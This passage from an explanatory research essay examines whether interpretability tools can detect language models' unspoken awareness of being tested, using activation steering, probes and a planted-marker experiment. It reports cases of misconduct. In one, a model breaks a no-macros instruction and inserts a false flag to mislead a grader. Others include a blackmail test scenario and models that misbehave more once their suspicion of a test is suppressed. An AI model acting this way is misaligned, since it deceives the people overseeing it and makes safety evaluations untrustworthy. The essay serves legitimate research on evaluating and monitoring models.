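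The researchers treated about 4% as the noise floor. The NLA measure exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations of Opus 4.6, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. But two flags in 50 transcripts, or 4%, are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation that scores just over 5% is not clearly above the noise.

Anthropic made a larger comparison in its audit of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. It applied a verbalizer at the colon after the word "Assistant", just before each reply, and removed conversations that mentioned evaluation or monitoring in their set-up. In automated safety audits, 7.6% of the model's turns showed awareness of being tested, most of it unspoken, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. In Claude Code transcripts, only 7 of about 2,700 turns showed it. But safety audits differ from ordinary coding in other ways besides being tests.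 In one audit scenario, for example, a user asked for help buying weapons-grade uranium. Anthropic notes that false alarms may be more common in real conversations with high stakes. A probe it built to detect the same awareness was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbalizer.

### The blackmail test

In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer named Kyle is going to retire it and is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 chose not to, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but the NLA's explanations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

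Across transcripts from the blackmail evaluation, however, the NLA measure was lower than the rate of spoken awareness. This was the only evaluation on which the model mentioned a test more than 5% of the time, so only it had many explicit statements to compare with the NLA's reports. Part of the shortfall comes from sampling. If a statement about being tested takes up 1% of a long response, a random sample of 50 tokens will include some of it only about 40% of the time, by the formula above.

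Sampling more tokens would not fix the remaining misses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that even explanations at tokens next to the model's statement of suspicion didn't express awareness of being tested. If an NLA can miss a suspicion that the model states in its output, a low score on another test is poor evidence that the model was unaware of being tested.

Anthropic had measured unspoken awareness on the same test with an activation oracle, as described in its system card for Opus 4.6 (the safety report that accompanies a release). It also sampled 50 tokens per transcript and flagged a transcript if any answer suggested awareness, but it found very high rates. The two verbalizers can't both be well calibrated. The oracle's question may have suggested some of its answers, and Anthropic ran the oracle only on the blackmail test, so there is no rate from real conversations for comparison.

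### Steering and more realistic prompts

In the second of three manipulations, after comparing tests with real use, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered the model. They took the difference between its activations on a prompt saying it was being tested and on a matched prompt, then added or subtracted this vector at every layer, scaled to a tenth of an activation's typical length. On all six evaluations they tried, adding the vector raised the NLA measure and subtracting it lowered the measure. This held even on general knowledge and science questions where the model never mentioned a test.

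They also reanalysed steered transcripts from the original audit of Opus 4.6. On six of nine alignment evaluations, the NLA measure and the model's own mentions of a test were both near zero to begin with. On the other three, stronger suppression steadily lowered both.

Steering is a useful check that the NLA responds to content about testing. But the researchers added the steering vector at every layer, including the one the NLA reads, so an NLA that reads activations at all should mention testing more often, whatever the unsteered activations contained.

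For the third manipulation, they had Claude rewrite the user prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic. One GPQA question began "You have prepared an unknown organic compound" and ended with four lettered options. In the rewritten version, a chemist explains that they ran a scan on something they had just made in the lab and asks which of four compounds it is. The NLA measure was the same or lower on all eleven evaluations. If the edits made no difference and ties were impossible, eleven results in the predicted direction would have a probability of

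$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{11} = \tfrac{1}{2048}$$

Ties were quite possible, though, since some evaluations already scored near zero, and several of the differences were within the noise.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that NLAs can detect unspoken awareness, but claim only that the measure and the model's actual suspicion move in the same direction. A score of 20% does not mean that the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. They recommend using the measure to compare evaluations or conditions.

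### A suspicion or a style of text

Šekrst and Geld accept that some state in the model tracks the difference between tests and real use, but they object that none of the manipulations shows this state to be a belief about being tested. A state that encodes how artificial a prompt is, or whether it is formatted like a benchmark, would change in the same way.

This reading explains the comparison with real use just as well, because tests look different from real conversations. It also explains the results with realistic prompts. The rewritten chemistry question lost its lettered options when it gained a plausible chemist, so either change could have lowered the measure. The main steering result fits both readings too, since it shows what the NLA reports after researchers insert content about testing. The artificiality reading is a weaker explanation for the three evaluations where suppression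 also reduced the model's own statements about a test, because the vector evidently affected something that leads the model to write that it is being tested. But the disputed claim is about evaluations where the model doesn't voice such awareness, and in these three it did.

Probes have already had this problem. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) examined probes that supposedly detect evaluation awareness in Llama 3.1 8B. Researchers usually train such probes on benchmark questions and ordinary chat, which differ in purpose and format. Devbunova added test prompts written as conversation and user requests rewritten as benchmark questions. The table shows how often each probe classified the prompts as an evaluation.

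| Prompts | Usual training | Training that separates purpose from format |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational test prompts | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Ordinary user requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The usual probe had learned to detect the format. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes the second probe as recovering a genuine signal of context, but that probe may have learned to recognise a dataset instead, because all the conversational test prompts came from one dataset of dialogues.

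An NLA isn't trained on labels that distinguish tests from chat, so it can't use quite the same shortcut. But its verbalizer could still decode a multiple-choice chemistry question from the activation and add the description "GPQA-style" itself.

Separating the two readings is harder than controlling for format, because a benchmark-like prompt is also a good reason to suspect a test, and a model that really suspected one would probably do so because of the same features. Researchers would need prompts that resemble a benchmark but give little reason to suspect a test, such as one from a student who pastes in an old exam question and asks for help with revision. If the NLA measure stayed high on such prompts, it would be tracking the style of the question. If it fell although the question was unchanged, that would be evidence against the artificiality reading.

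### Behaviour with the suspicion suppressed

Auditors most need to know whether this state, whatever it is, changes what the model does. For the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic subtracted several vectors related to evaluation awareness and repeated its behavioural tests. As controls, it used vectors from pairs of sentences unrelated to evaluation awareness, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving it.

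One vector, made by contrasting "an AI undergoing testing via a simulated conversation with a user" with an AI having a conversation with a user, had a clear effect. Suppressing it made the model mention tests less and misbehave moderately more in automated audits, mainly by cooperating with misuse and with harmful instructions from the system prompt. The model's rate of misbehaviour rose above the normal rate for Claude Opus 4.5, but not above that for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Control vectors had much smaller effects, so the change was probably not caused by general disruption to the model.

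This is good evidence that the model uses some of the content in that vector. It is less clear that the content is a suspicion of being tested. Two other vectors, which Anthropic built from varied system prompts about evaluation, had much smaller effects. Anthropic also suggests that considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. If so, the model would also consider this with a real malicious user, and the developers would have less reason to worry that it behaves well only when it suspects a test.

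On three other tests, including blackmail, misbehaviour stayed near zero under every vector. However, the oracle's readings on the blackmail test remained fairly high after steering. If those readings are right, the model still suspected a test, so the result doesn't show that it would refuse to blackmail anyone without that suspicion. Suppression had no noticeable effect on sycophancy, cooperation with deceiving users or the model's scores on biology questions.

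Anthropic later found similar results with an earlier version of Mythos Preview, where cooperation with misuse and harmful system prompts increased modestly and the effects on deception and power-seeking were limited. Evidence from other developers' models is mixed. Donnelly and colleagues cite Abdelnabi and Salem, who found that steering models' awareness of tests changed their safety-related behaviour, but in different directions for different models. They also cite Knecht and colleagues, who added or removed written statements of awareness and found at most small effects on open models' answers.

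None of these experiments tested an NLA's claim directly. The vectors came from contrasting prompts and were applied at many tokens, so the results don't show that the suspicion an NLA reported at one token affected that particular reply. The deletion test from the visa example would address this.

### A false flag for a grader

A model may also act on the expectation that a program or another model will grade its work. In a training transcript, Claude Mythos Preview had instructions to complete a task without macros, but it used one and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the NLA's explanations contained explicit reasoning about a presumed grader and described the line as a trick to mislead it. The model's written output contained none of this reasoning.

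The explanation is plausible, and it describes the kind of motive an auditor would want to find. However, a careful reader could also infer it from the script. A script that uses a macro but includes a flag saying it doesn't is suspicious, and the flag's obvious audience is a checker. The verbalizer could have decoded the macro and the flag, then inferred the motive. Alternatively, the model may have written the flag because scripts with such flags had scored well in training, without representing a grader at that moment.

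Fraser-Taliente and colleagues followed this case with the toy reward experiment, in which editing an explanation changed whether Opus 4.6 gave odd or even numbers. The result supports the general idea that a model can act on unspoken information about rewards, but the experiment used a different model and a prompt with an explicit reward formula. Deleting the content about a grader just before the model writes the flag would test the macro case directly.

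Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that awareness of graders increased during training and was lower in deployment. Steering against this awareness changed how Mythos 5 communicated in coding tasks, so at least some of this content affects behaviour.

### A model that marks the tests it recognises

Donnelly and colleagues tried to create the missing labels for unspoken awareness. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models, called X100, that add the sign § to their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training taught the model to keep the sign in its answers but not to discuss tests in its reasoning. They then used the sign as the label for each prompt.

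The label responds strongly to what the model is told, so it does not merely reflect multiple-choice formatting. When the system prompt identified the model as an X100, the sign appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of general knowledge. Adding that the model was not being evaluated cut this to 0.1%, although the questions looked the same. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, telling the model that it was being evaluated raised the rate from 5% to 94%.

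Without such a statement, though, the model mostly relied on how much the question looked like a test. The sign appeared on 72% of the prompts where the original Qwen model had remarked that the question resembled a test, and on 17% of the rest. It appeared on 11% of the prompts where the original model had suspected that the user was trying to evaluate it, and on 24% of the rest. The planted awareness is therefore more like recognising an exam question than suspecting that a blackmail scenario is staged.

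The researchers built activation oracles from the original Qwen model, which had never learned what the sign meant. They gave each oracle an activation from before the sign appeared and asked, "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?" They compared the oracles with linear probes and with the Jacobian lens, a method that estimates which words an activation makes more likely. The table gives the AUC of the best version of each method for predicting the sign just before the model began its reasoning.

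| Prompts | Activation oracle | Probe | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user requests (WildChat) | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Reasoning problems (BBH) | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Harmful requests with test-like cues (EvalAwareBench) | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Harmful requests with hints of a test (Triggers) | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

The oracle's median was 0.63. This overstates its performance, because the researchers chose the best of 18 ways of reading its answer using these same results. A Qwen model with no oracle training reached 0.58 with the same selection. The scores on the reasoning problems are also suspect, because a method could do well by recognising the prompt's format. Whether a prompt began with "Answer" or "Make" predicted the sign with an AUC of 0.97.

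These figures may somewhat understate the oracles' performance. If the model privately suspected a user's purpose but didn't add the sign, the study would mark an oracle's correct report of that suspicion as wrong. This could matter most on the two sets of harmful requests, where the original model had often voiced such suspicions. But an auditor still couldn't tell a correct report from a false alarm, so the oracles wouldn't work as detectors. The study did not test NLAs.

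In this model, a direction can also control the sign without detecting it. Donnelly and colleagues derived a direction by contrasting evaluation and deployment prompts, then steered with it at six layers. On ordinary user requests, steering towards evaluation raised the rate of the sign from 15% to 38%, and steering towards deployment lowered it to 1%. But the same kind of direction, read from the activations before the model began its reasoning, predicted the sign no better than chance on those requests (an AUC of 0.48). In the earlier experiments on invented places, by contrast, a direction detected perfectly but failed to control. An auditor who finds that steering with "this is a test" changes a model's behaviour therefore can't assume that the same direction will reveal when the model suspects a test by itself.
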